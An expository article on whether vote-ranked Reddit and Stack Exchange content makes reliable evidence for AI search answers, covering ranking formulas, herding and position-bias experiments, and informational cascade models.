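# Whether upvote-ranked crowd content is a sound evidence base for AI answers

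## What is an upvote score, and how does it reach an AI answer?

Reddit and Stack Exchange are websites whose users write the content and decide, by voting, which of it other people see first. Reddit is made up of discussion communities called subreddits, where one user posts a link, picture or question and others comment underneath. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. On both, readers vote by clicking an up or down arrow beside an item. The item's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, as defined in Stack Overflow's *alternate sorting orders* (2009).

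Morris (2022) reported in *Fortune* that Reddit's users wrote 430 million posts and more than 2.5 billion comments and cast 24 billion upvotes in 2022. AI developers train language models on such material, and their search products fetch and summarize it. Upvote-ranked content, which is user-written content ordered on the page mainly by votes, therefore becomes the evidence behind answers to people who never see the votes. The value of that order as evidence depends on how it comes about.

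### A thread about a wet phone

Take an invented thread. On a Saturday morning somebody asks a subreddit about phones what to do with one that has just been in the sink. The first comment, four minutes later, recommends a night in a bag of rice. The second is a joke about cooking times. Towards noon a repair technician advises switching the phone off, leaving the charger alone and letting the phone dry in moving air, and adds that rice does no good. Suppose that the technician is right. By evening the votes stand like this:

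| Comment | Upvotes | Downvotes | Score | Share of upvotes | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 80 | 20 | 60 | 80% | 0.71 |
| Joke | 40 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 0.54 |
| Technician | 9 | 1 | 8 | 90% | 0.60 |

Someone asks an AI search assistant about a wet phone. The system finds the thread, takes the top comment, and writes that users recommend leaving the phone in rice overnight. The person doesn't see the twenty downvotes or the technician's reply, which was posted three hours later and received ten votes in total.

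### From votes to an order

The simplest way to order posts is by score, which puts the joke above the technician's post. This is a general problem, because score grows with the size of the audience as well as with approval. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, compared an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings to one with 5,500 and 4,500. The first has more approval, at 60% against 55%, but the second ranks higher because its score is 1,000 and the first's is 200. Sorting by the share of upvotes can instead favor items with very few votes, since a single upvote and no downvotes gives 100%.

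For posts, where readers want news, Reddit added age. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, set out the "hot" order as it then stood:

hot = y · log₁₀(z) + t / 45,000

In this formula, t is the number of seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to the moment of posting, z is the absolute value of the score (or 1 if the score is zero), and y is 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the score is positive, zero or negative. Newer posts start with more points because their t is larger, while old posts do not lose points as they age. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the score to rank level with one posted 12.5 hours later. The developer notes in mitodl's *Sorting* also explain this. Because of the logarithm, early votes count more than later ones, so a rise in score from 1 to 10 adds as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000.

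Miller tried to derive the formula from what a visitor might want. He gave a visitor +1 for a new story she likes, −1 for a new story she dislikes and nothing for a story she has already seen. With U upvotes, D downvotes, an age of t seconds and a rate λ at which visitors return, the expected value of showing a story is then (U − D)/(U + D + 2) · e^(−λt). Its logarithm has three terms:

ln(U − D) − ln(U + D + 2) − λt

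For posts with a positive score, Reddit's formula has the first and last terms but lacks the middle one, which divides by the total number of votes. Miller found that without this term, the ranking strongly favours items that draw many votes, even if a large share of those votes are negative. In his earlier example, the item with 60% approval would have to be almost nine hours younger than the item with 55% to rank equally. In the derivation, "hot" is meant to show something fresh and agreeable to a person who comes back every five or six hours, with no measure of whether it is true.

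Comments got a different treatment. In 2009 Reddit introduced an order under the name "best", which sorts by the lower end of the Wilson confidence interval, a device from 1927 for estimating a proportion from a small sample. If p is the share of upvotes, n the number of votes and z a constant that is 1.96 at 95% confidence, then

lower bound = [ p + z²/(2n) − z · √( (p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)) / n ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

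For the rice comment, with p = 0.8 and n = 100, the top of the fraction is 0.8 + 0.0192 − 0.0807 = 0.7385 and the bottom is 1.0384, which gives 0.71. For the technician's comment, with p = 0.9 and n = 10, the top is 0.9 + 0.192 − 0.267 = 0.825 and the bottom is 1.384, which gives 0.60. The rice comment therefore ranks higher despite its lower share of upvotes, because luck can shift the share more when there are only ten votes. The technician's comment still ranks above the joke.

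The formula corrects for small samples but not for votes that influence each other, because it treats voters like poll respondents who were each asked separately. Suppose only ten of the rice comment's hundred voters decided independently, eight in favour and two against, and nine others copied each of them. The real evidence is then eight votes out of ten, which has a lower bound of 0.49 and would put the rice comment at the bottom of the thread. The formula still returns 0.71 because it uses only the vote counts.

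Randall Munroe, the cartoonist who explained the change on Reddit's blog, was quoted by Stack Overflow as saying that a comment wrongly ranked high on little data will quickly collect more data and sink. That works if the new readers judge for themselves and if the good comment at the bottom gets read. Designers of rival software doubt the second condition. *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm*, a design note for Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, complains that the Wilson order ignores time, so early comments gather the upvotes and later ones stay unseen. Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) makes the same complaint. Both are practitioners' complaints, whereas experiments that plant a single early vote test the matter properly.

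### What besides votes orders Reddit's posts

Reddit has never said much about how it ranks content, so outsiders have to infer the rest. Mills, who studied its voting system at Lancaster University, noted that for a long time the site's information pages gave only basic notes on how it operated.

The most thorough recent attempt, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026), covers r/popular, a feed that gathers active posts from nearly all subreddits and shows them to every visitor in the same order. The researchers recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023, drew a random sample of 10,000 posts, and modelled what kept a post near the top. A post with twice as many votes in the last ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Having twice as many total comments was associated with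 92% higher odds, and being twice as old with 39% lower odds. However, a post with double the score of an otherwise similar post had 48% lower odds of staying. The researchers call this counterintuitive and suspect an unmeasured factor. A high-scoring post with no more fresh votes than its rivals may be past its peak popularity.

To better judge whether new comments affect a post's rank, the team compared posts with similar ages, titles, ranks and comment histories that differed in how many comments they had just received. Receiving more than eleven comments within ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up by about 11% and lowered its odds of moving down by about 12%. Rank changes also affected commenting. Posts that climbed at least one place then received about 8% more comments, and those that climbed five or more places received about 10% more. The share of toxic or moderator-removed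 comments made no significant difference to a post's movement.

These findings are observational, and the models leave most of the variation unexplained, so they shouldn't be treated as Reddit's formula. Still, comments fairly clearly raise a post's position, and a higher position brings more comments. Arguments produce comments as readily as helpful exchanges do, so a high position on such a feed is evidence of recent activity but only weak evidence of approval.

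Reddit has since moved further from showing everyone posts in the same order. Its home feed already had a machine-learned "Best" sort for posts (described by Social Media Today), which shares only its name with the "best" order for comments. In December 2025 Reddit announced that it would stop showing r/popular to new users (The Express Tribune, *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds*, 2025). In October 2026 it introduced separate "For You" and "Following" feeds. "Following" holds posts from the subreddits a user has joined (Bell, *Reddit is adding a 'for you' feed for recommendations*, 2026), and "For You" mixes those with recommendations based on the user's interests and activity (Slashdot, *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed*, 2026). A recommendation system shows a post to people who are predicted to like it, so the post's score partly measures how well the system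 chose the audience.

### What a vote expresses, and who casts it

An upvote on the rice comment may mean "this is true", "this was useful", "this is what I would have said" or "I like this person's tone". On the joke, it may mean "I laughed". Reddit doesn't record the reason. Slashdot, an older technology site, lets raters choose labels such as "informative", "insightful" and "funny", whereas Reddit combines all votes into one number. Much of what people do on Reddit also has little to do with finding things out. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, wrote in Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* that visitors to the largest communities mostly come to laugh, ask questions, judge and find entertainment. In November 2025, the subreddit "mildlyinfuriating" had more than ten million weekly visitors, while "news" had fewer than five million.

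In *Randomize HN*, Luu (2013) observed that most people on Hacker News, another site that ranks by votes, seem to vote on an article's title and not on its content. The evidence is an informal observation that when an article has a misleading title, commenters tend to respond to the title until somebody points out the error.

Most readers do not vote. The 24 billion upvotes of 2022 come to about 66 million a day, and Reddit reported 116 million daily visitors in late 2025. Even if voting has doubled since 2022, that is little more than one upvote per visitor per day, from people who may scroll past dozens of items. Whether people vote also depends on what they think of an item. As Miller pointed out, many people who find something mediocre will not bother to rate it, so the score leaves out their opinion. Huffman objected that r/popular showed what the most active users like, "which is not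 the same thing" as what is popular.

Votes are also distributed very unevenly. All the posts and comments of 2022 received an average of about eight votes each, whereas a typical post in the sample of Chan and colleagues had a score of around 13,000. An ordinary comment's score reflects the opinions of only a few people.

### How votes get into a model

Votes reach an AI system by three routes: the filtering of training text, preference data, and retrieval.

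Scores can first affect an AI answer when a developer filters training data. A developer with more web text than is worth training on needs a quick way to judge quality, and can use scores for this. The developer keeps the items that score above some threshold, or the pages that high-scoring posts link to, and drops the rest. With a threshold of ten, the training data would include the rice answer and the joke from the wet-phone thread, but not the technician's answer.

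Preference data are pairs of texts labelled to show which one people preferred. Two replies to the same question with different scores make such a pair, such as the rice reply at 60 and the moving-air reply at 8, so nobody has to pay a labeller. From many pairs, a developer trains a reward model to score texts as the voters would, then uses those scores to train another model. The second model learns general preferences about answers, which it may apply to questions that no thread discussed.

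In retrieval, the system fetches documents or comments when somebody asks a question. Basing the answer on those sources instead of on training alone is called grounding, and combining them into one text is called synthesis. Reddit Answers, the site's own AI search tool, works from Reddit discussions. Votes affect the answer if the system selects comments by score or simply takes those at the top of the page. The advantage of retrieval over the other routes is that it can reflect later votes. If readers turn against the rice comment next week, the next search can use the new ranking, while a model already trained on the old one keeps what it learned.

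### What sound evidence would require

Three faults in voting recur in the research. Herding is voting that follows earlier votes instead of the voter's own judgment. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) recounts a comparison by Wu and Huberman, who found that when users could see earlier ratings before they voted, opinions tended to become neutral or form a polarized consensus. Position bias is the tendency to read and choose items higher on the page, whatever their quality. Majority error occurs when most voters favour a wrong answer, so that more votes make that answer look better supported.

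Voted content should pass four tests before an AI answer relies on it. The obvious one is accuracy, meaning how often the top-voted answer is right by some standard other than the votes. A high score cannot establish accuracy because people vote for such mixed reasons.

A hundred votes represent a hundred separate judgments only if the voters judge independently. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right and judge alone, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them instead copy the first, the vote is unanimous but still has only a 60% chance of being right. Independence does not correct for voters who are each more likely to be wrong than right. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the independent majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

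Coverage is the extent to which a ranked page shows the views people hold in roughly their true proportions. A thread's top comments can be accurate and still give poor coverage if the people who disagree have left the subreddit, never vote, or write comments that sink too low for anyone to read. This may matter little for questions of fact. On questions where informed people differ, an AI summary of the top comments would present one camp's view as everyone's.

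The last test is how hard it is to manipulate the order on purpose. If the wet-phone thread is sorted by score, a seller of drying sachets would need 61 upvotes to pass the rice comment. Under the Wilson order, ten upvotes from ten false accounts would be enough if nobody downvoted, because ten upvotes out of ten votes give a lower bound of 0.72.

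## How much can one early vote change the final score?

Copying earlier votes can be reasonable. If forty people have upvoted the advice to put a wet phone in rice, a reader who knows little about phones has some evidence that it works. But that evidence is weaker if most of the forty had also copied earlier votes. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this problem. It defines an informational cascade as beginning when a person does best to follow those ahead of her, whatever her own information. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model of herd behaviour, also in 1992.

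### A crowd that reasons well and ends up wrong

In the simplest version, people choose one after another between two options, say rice and moving air, with no initial reason to favour either. Each person has a private signal that points to the right option 70% of the time. She also sees what everyone before her chose, but not their signals. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

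The first person has only her signal, so she follows it and is right 70% of the time. The second person can work out her signal from her choice. If his own agrees, he chooses the same option. If it disagrees, he has one signal each way and tosses the coin. The chances for the first two people are therefore:

- both right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- both wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
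- one of each: 0.21

If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. If they agree, she joins them even if her own signal points the other way. Suppose that both chose rice and her signal favours moving air. Her signal cancels the first person's. The second person's choice is weaker evidence, because a coin may have decided it. After a first vote for rice, he would choose rice 85% of the time if rice were right and 65% of the time if it were wrong. That leaves a 57% chance that rice is right, so she chooses rice. Because she would have chosen rice whatever her signal, nobody can infer her signal from her choice. The fourth person therefore has the same evidence as she had and also chooses rice whatever his signal, as does everyone after him.

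Each pair that follows a split has the same odds as the first, so the share of runs that end in the wrong cascade is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. A crowd of ten million does no better than a crowd of ten, because the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.04%.

One person alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so the whole queue lowers the error rate by only about five percentage points. Three people who chose separately and took a majority vote would be wrong 22% of the time, which is better than the endless queue. More accurate signals help, but even if each is right 90% of the time, the queue still settles on the wrong option in 6% of runs.

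The agreement is also fragile because it rests on so little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a small amount of new public information, or the arrival of someone with a better signal, can reverse the crowd's choice. They compared their model with one in which people see each other's signals as well as their choices. In that second model, contrary signals keep adding up after the crowd has settled, and enough of them reverse its choice. On a real site, comments that give reasons reveal some of these signals, while a vote count shows only the choices.

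Unlike the people in the model, Reddit voters can abstain, lose nothing by being wrong, and see a running total instead of a sequence of choices. The model therefore gives a reason to distrust a large, lopsided vote, but no estimate of how far real voters follow one another.

### A random first vote on a news site

Counting votes on existing pages can't isolate the effect of an early vote, because a good answer attracts votes both early and late, which looks just like herding. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) found that ordinary regression on Stack Exchange data overstated the influence of initial votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, compared with a statistical method meant to separate that influence from the quality of the answer. Adding votes at random avoids this problem because the comments that receive them are on average no better than the rest.

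Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a news site similar to Reddit whose name they could not disclose. Between December 2010 and May 2011, they gave some new comments an upvote when they were posted, gave others a downvote, and left the rest alone. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that 4,049 of the 101,281 comments received the upvote and 1,942 the downvote, roughly the ratio in which the site's own users voted. Readers then cast 308,515 votes across all the comments, about three per comment.

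Comments that started with an upvote were 32% more likely than untouched comments to get an upvote from the next person who saw them, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Readers downvoted the boosted comments about as often as the others, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Meta*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

Aral (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014) gave the site's mean score as 1.9, so a 25% rise means the planted vote brought in only about half a vote more. If every vote had this effect, roughly a third of an average score would consist of votes prompted by earlier votes. The true share is probably lower, since a first vote should matter more than a tenth vote, but even a smaller share breaks the Wilson formula's assumption that each vote is a separate judgment. The effect was also uneven. Boosted comments were 30% more likely to reach a score of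 10 or more, and a search system is most likely to pick up high-scoring comments.

Some readers followed a planted downvote with their own, but more upvoted the comment, apparently because they thought the downvote was unfair. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explained that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run, so the downvoted comments ended with about the same score as the untouched ones.

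He also described how the team tested a less worrying explanation for the 25%, that an early upvote only draws in more of the people who tend to upvote, without changing anyone's judgment. The researchers followed the same users across many comments and found little sign of this. The planted votes brought out more voters, but they also raised the share of upvotes within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

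Herding depended on the subject. MIT News reported that it appeared in politics, culture and society, and business, but that the researchers detected none in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether subjectivity or emotion explained the difference, and nobody had an answer. Perhaps readers can check a claim about software more easily than one about politics. However, the null results are weak evidence on their own, because 4,049 upvoted comments across seven subjects average fewer than 600 each. If the pattern is real, scores are least informative to an AI system on political and cultural questions, where people are also most likely to disagree.

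### The same test on Reddit

Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran two such experiments on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014, reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and, with equal odds, upvoted it, downvoted it or did nothing. It voted either at once or after a random delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same with the newest comment under a post that was gaining popularity. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes.

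| | News site, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items given an upvote | 4,049 | 30,998 | 35,704 |
| Items given a downvote | 1,942 | 30,796 | 31,830 |
| Untouched items | 95,290 | 31,225 | 28,952 |
| Mean final score after an upvote | +25% | +11.02% | no significant change |
| Mean final score after a downvote | no significant change | −5.15% | −37.4% |
| Do votes affect the display order? | no | yes | yes |

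The comment experiment covered 96,486 comments. The paper's introduction gives 128,316, which is the same total with the 31,830 downvoted comments counted twice. The uneven group sizes are a more serious concern. With equal odds, each of the three groups should have had about 32,000 comments, give or take a few hundred, but the upvoted group has nearly 7,000 more than the untouched one, which is too large a gap to be due to chance. If some comments are missing from the data and those comments were unusual, the comparison is less reliable than a randomized experiment should be. The post experiment does not have this problem.

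The averages are not typical of most posts. At least half ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments received no votes. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the post experiment, noted that a planted upvote did not change the median score, while a downvote lowered it from 2 to 1. The gains from upvotes went mainly to posts that were already doing well. An upvoted post was 7.9% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000, although so few posts get that far that the second figure must be imprecise. A downvote did not reduce a post's chance of a very high score, but it reduced a comment's chance by 46.6%.

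The timing of a vote mattered less than the researchers expected. A vote cast on a post after an hour had nearly the same effect as an immediate one. On comments, however, the effect of an upvote shrank as the delay grew, and after an hour it was no longer statistically significant. Effects also varied by community: of the 500 subreddits with the most posts in the sample, 22% showed a significant effect of upvotes and about as many showed a significant effect of downvotes, but only 5.4% showed both.

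### Why the experiments disagree about downvotes

In their 2015 report, Glenski and colleagues said the reason for the disagreement was unclear. A year later, Glenski and Weninger attributed most of it to how the two sites ordered comments. On the news site, votes did not affect the order, so a comment with a planted downvote stayed where it was, and readers who thought the vote unfair could see the comment and counteract the vote. On Reddit, a downvote also moves the comment down the page, where fewer people will see it.

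A new Reddit comment starts with a score of 1. If that counts as one upvote out of one, the Wilson formula gives the comment a lower bound of 0.21, and a single downvote cuts the bound to 0.09. The comment then ranks below every comment that nobody has voted on, which means most comments in a busy thread. Reddit also showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a large thread one downvote could remove a comment from view.

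By the same arithmetic, an upvote lifts a new comment to 0.34, above all the untouched ones, so if display order were the only influence, upvotes should also raise final scores. Glenski and Weninger's sampling may explain why they found no clear gain. Their program chose comments that were probably already among the first 200, and some were replies to prominent comments, so an upvote could add much less visibility than a downvote could remove. They could not test this because they did not record each comment's position on the page.

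The sites also differed in their social ties and voting norms. Users of the news site could mark others as friends, and the sociologist Duncan Watts, commenting to MIT News, attributed the corrections to these friends. Such ties are rare on Reddit, where Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of comments replied to someone the writer had never replied to before. Reddit also discourages downvotes except on spam and irrelevant or improper material, so readers there may take a downvote more seriously, though neither experiment tested that.

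Some of the disagreement is statistical. When a few items score in the thousands and most score 1 or 2, the mean depends heavily on which group those few fall into. For posts, the differences in the mean became clear only after the researchers removed the top 1% of scores. They also used tests that compare whole distributions, which showed that upvoted comments scored slightly higher than untouched ones. At each delay, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was between 2 and 6 percentage points. "No effect on comments" therefore means no clear rise in the average. Muchnik and colleagues had only 1,942 downvoted comments, too few to rule out a fall as small as the 5% seen in Reddit's posts. But they would almost certainly have detected a fall of 37%, so the disagreement about comments is not only statistical.

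The Reddit result is more relevant to an AI system that reads Reddit comments, despite its uneven groups, because it comes from the site's own ranking. A useful comment may be missing from the top of a thread only because it annoyed its first reader, who downvoted it.

### Awards on Reddit in 2025

All these votes date from 2010 to 2014, and users may have changed since. The most similar recent experiment used awards, which are badges that one user buys for another's post or comment. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) gave awards priced in dollars to fairly inexperienced users in 12 subreddits between April 2025 and January 2026. Each award came from either an apparently human account or an obvious bot, and its message either praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity or said that the post had won a lottery.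 Including a control group that received nothing, the experiment had nine conditions and 2,442 cases.

In the next 12 hours, the recipients did not write more than the control group, and those who had won a bot's lottery wrote less. The recipients' new posts and comments generally did not attract more votes or replies either. One exception was an award from a human account that praised the user's moral integrity, which was followed by more votes. However, the researchers noted that this result disappears under a stricter test that corrects for the number of comparisons.

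This is limited evidence about herding because an award differs from a vote. An award adds nothing to the score, and only the recipient could read the message or see who had sent it. The outcome also differed, since Oda and colleagues measured what the recipient did next, while the earlier experiments measured what other people did to the same item. *Good Question!* (2026), which describes a randomized upvote experiment on Stack Overflow, similarly notes that Wikipedia awards do not affect any ranking, whereas an upvote on a question changes who sees it and may bring in answers it would not otherwise have received.

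The null result is also uncertain because it contradicts an earlier Reddit experiment, in which anonymous awards led people to contribute more. That experiment had a larger sample and took place before Reddit rebuilt its award system. Oda and colleagues suggested that users may have grown more cynical, and that awards, likes and upvotes may all be losing their effect. For upvotes, this is a guess that could be tested by repeating the vote experiments on today's Reddit.

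### Does herding make the top answer worse?

None of the researchers who planted votes checked whether the comments were true. They measured shifts in score, which need not reduce accuracy. A random upvote is as likely to help a good comment as a bad one, so it adds noise to the ranking, which does the most harm where scores are close. In the wet-phone thread, an extra 25% would raise the technician's comment from 8 to 10, still far below the rice advice at 60. In a thread about a rare fault in an old printer, where two answers have scores of 2 and 1, a single vote can decide which comes first before anyone has tried the advice.

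Herding might even help a group find good content. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) compared people who could see earlier votes on explanations with people who voted independently. In an art course, visible votes led to significantly more unequal totals, a common sign of herding, and a computer science course showed a trend in the same direction. The researchers thought herding had helped the group find good explanations more efficiently by directing attention to promising ones. Unequal totals alone therefore can't show whether the votes people followed were right.

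Lending lets researchers check a crowd's judgment against an outcome that does not depend on votes, because borrowers either repay or default. *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online* (Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát, 2023) examined 27,624 loans on Prosper, an American site where many small lenders jointly fund a stranger's loan and can see each other's latest contributions. It measured herding by how closely each contribution matched the ones just before it. Whether a loan turned out well depended on the record of the lenders whom others imitated, not on herding alone. Crowds that followed lenders with a history of repaid loans tended to pick loans that did not default.

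Reddit readers can't follow the better judges this way because they see only a vote total, without names. The lending result therefore doesn't support trusting herds on Reddit, though it does suggest that a site could make herding less harmful by recording voters' past accuracy.

### Hiding the score

If visible scores cause herding, a site could hide them while people vote. Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide a comment's score for between one minute and one day after it appears. Readers can still vote during that time, and the page can still sort comments by their hidden scores, so readers can guess which ones are ahead. The setting leaves this order in place, and Glenski and Weninger blamed order for most of the effect on posts.

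Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, tested the setting on subreddits about programming and data science. Of 226 such communities, 34 hid scores, half of them for an hour or less. The researchers matched these with 34 similar communities that showed scores, and compared the discussions over five and a half months:

| | Scores hidden | Scores visible |
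|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 80% | 71% |
| Replies with links, per post | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.14 | 0.24 |

More people posted replies, both useful and useless, when scores were hidden, but they put less work into them. Tausczik and Cupani attribute this to public scores making it harder to get noticed while also rewarding effort.

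They had also predicted that hiding scores would draw attention away from the earliest comments, but found little or no evidence of it. Reddit does not release the times of votes, so they relied on indirect measures: words of agreement and disagreement, and who replied to whom. The comparison was also not randomized. Before matching, the communities that hid scores had about twice as many moderators, and a reply counted as poor if moderators had deleted it or if its score was zero or less. Closer moderation could therefore explain part of the difference in poor replies. Whether hiding scores reduces herding in the votes themselves remains untested on Reddit.

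The LessWrong post *lesswrong shows you social signals before the comment* made a similar proposal, to hide scores for the first hour. One objection was that people read only a fraction of what they scroll past and need the scores to choose. Another user objected that they often upvote comments that seem to have received an unfair early downvote, and couldn't spot them if the score were hidden. On the news site, such upvotes stopped planted downvotes from having a lasting effect. Hiding scores might therefore reduce the advantage of a lucky first upvote but also make an unlucky first downvote harder to undo.

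## Does ranking by popularity put the best answer first?

In the wet-phone thread, the rice comment was nearly alone at the top of the page for three hours before the technician replied. People who opened the thread saw rice first, some of them upvoted it, and their votes kept it on top. Every popularity ranking, meaning any order that puts items with more votes higher, has this loop, because an item's position influences the votes it gets next.

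Experiments with planted votes show that early votes can have a lasting effect. But each thread runs only once, so nobody can see which comment would have won if the first few readers had been different people. Finding out requires running the same contest several times.

### The same songs in eight separate markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how seeing a song's popularity affects people's choices. They set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers. Visitors chose songs to hear, rated them, and could then download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split into eight groups, or "worlds", and also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Each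 world started with no downloads.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, which was sorted by downloads for visitors who could see the counts. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results of both:

| | Grid in random order | Single column |
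|---|---|---|
| Inequality, counts hidden | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inequality, counts visible | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability, counts hidden | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, counts visible | 0.008 | 0.0127 |

Inequality here is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal downloads and approaches 1 if one song has nearly all of them. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1%, so a value of 0.0127 means that a song's share differed between worlds by more than half the average share. In a passage in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, Watts writes that one song came first in one world and fortieth in another.

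Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who couldn't see download counts. Among visitors who could see them, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If answers behave like songs, the top-ranked answer is unlikely to be among the worst, but its lead over other decent answers may be due to luck.

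A market might still correct itself in time. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) describes how this can happen when many people pick whatever is popular, but enough of them pick the best option to give others a reason to do the same, until it takes the lead. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested this by showing 12,207 people songs with their popularity order inverted. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the best songs eventually recovered.

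The original data also show some correction. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late downloads in the 2006 experiments. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the late downloads were closer than the early ones to the choices of people who saw no download counts. In the sorted column, the average rank correlation with those choices rose from 0.575 to 0.660.

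However, more time may not produce a single winner. Krumme and colleagues simulated the sorted market for 100,000 listens instead of the original 2,500 or so. Listeners found better songs on average, downloading 51 of every 100 they tried instead of 39. But unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083, so the order of the songs still depended heavily on how each market had started. Without visible counts, unpredictability fell to 0.00005.

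Hashemi and colleagues also repeated the design with 168,480 AI agents, simulated visitors run by 13 language models that read lyrics and recommended songs. When the agents could see earlier recommendations, most agent populations moved further from their independent choices than people had and did not reliably correct themselves. More capable models were less affected, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the list was sorted. The comparison is rough because people heard music while the agents read text. Still, it is a reason not to assume that rankings on a site with many AI voters would be corrected as well as they were in the music market.

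### Does position change what people read or what they think?

Krumme and colleagues concluded that songs at the top of the list in the music market got more downloads because more people tried them, not because their position made people like them more. In their model, a song's title, position and download count affect whether somebody plays it, but only its quality affects whether they then download it. The evidence is indirect. A simulation based on this model came close to the inequality and unpredictability of the real markets.

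In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with imitation pages of Reddit's r/popular feed. They showed 585 people screenshots of ten posts and asked them to select up to three they wanted to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions. A post in positions six to ten had about 40% lower odds of being selected than at the top, though only 27 participants gave position as a reason. Position made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. Hiding the vote and comment counts made no significant difference either, perhaps because all ten posts were already popular.

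People also vote on things they have not read, so dividing an item's upvotes by its number of readers is not enough to correct for the effect of its position. This correction would largely work if position affected only what people read. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which 73% of votes on posts came from people who had not opened them.

Position also affects choices between answers. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, studied Stack Exchange's switch in August 2009 from listing answers with equal scores oldest first to listing them in random order. The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get the next vote when it always came first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older one's chance was about 0.45 when listed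 first and 0.35 in random order. This implies a chance of about 0.25 when listed second, so moving down one place would lose it nearly half its votes.

The same researchers asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to choose the best answer to questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners. Some workers saw answers with invented scores, sorted by score. When these workers saw two answers, the top one received 58% of their choices. When they saw eight, the top four together received 68%. Once the researchers accounted for position, the size of the invented score made no significant difference. The scores seem to have worked mainly by making people trust the order. Without scores, workers who saw two answers chose the lower one more often than the top one, which the researchers could not explain.

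For questions with two answers, votes on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites were split between the positions in almost the same way as the workers' choices in the experiment. This is worrying because the experiment's order was arbitrary, and if the real order reflected quality, the top answer should have had a larger advantage on the real sites. It did with eight answers, so quality probably matters there too, but much of the top answer's lead may come from its position.

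### An experiment with known answers

In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of answer quality and position separately by asking questions with exact answers, such as the number of dots in a picture or the ratio of two areas. A third of the roughly 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers typed their own guesses, and the rest chose between two randomly generated answers, one above the other.

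When the researchers said nothing about the order, people chose the first answer 52% of the time. When they labeled it the more popular one, people chose it 59% of the time, although its position was random. Both answers were in plain view, so a failure to scroll can't explain the difference. Position may affect judgment more here than in the music market because people know whether they like a song but can't easily tell how many dots are in a picture.

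The researchers described the choices with this formula:

Pr(choose first) = r/2 + (1 − r)[p + (1 − p)s]

- r is the probability that a person picks at random, which favours each answer half the time.
- p is the probability that a person who does not pick at random takes the first answer regardless of its quality.
- s is the probability that a person who does neither prefers the first answer, because it is closer to her own unstated guess.

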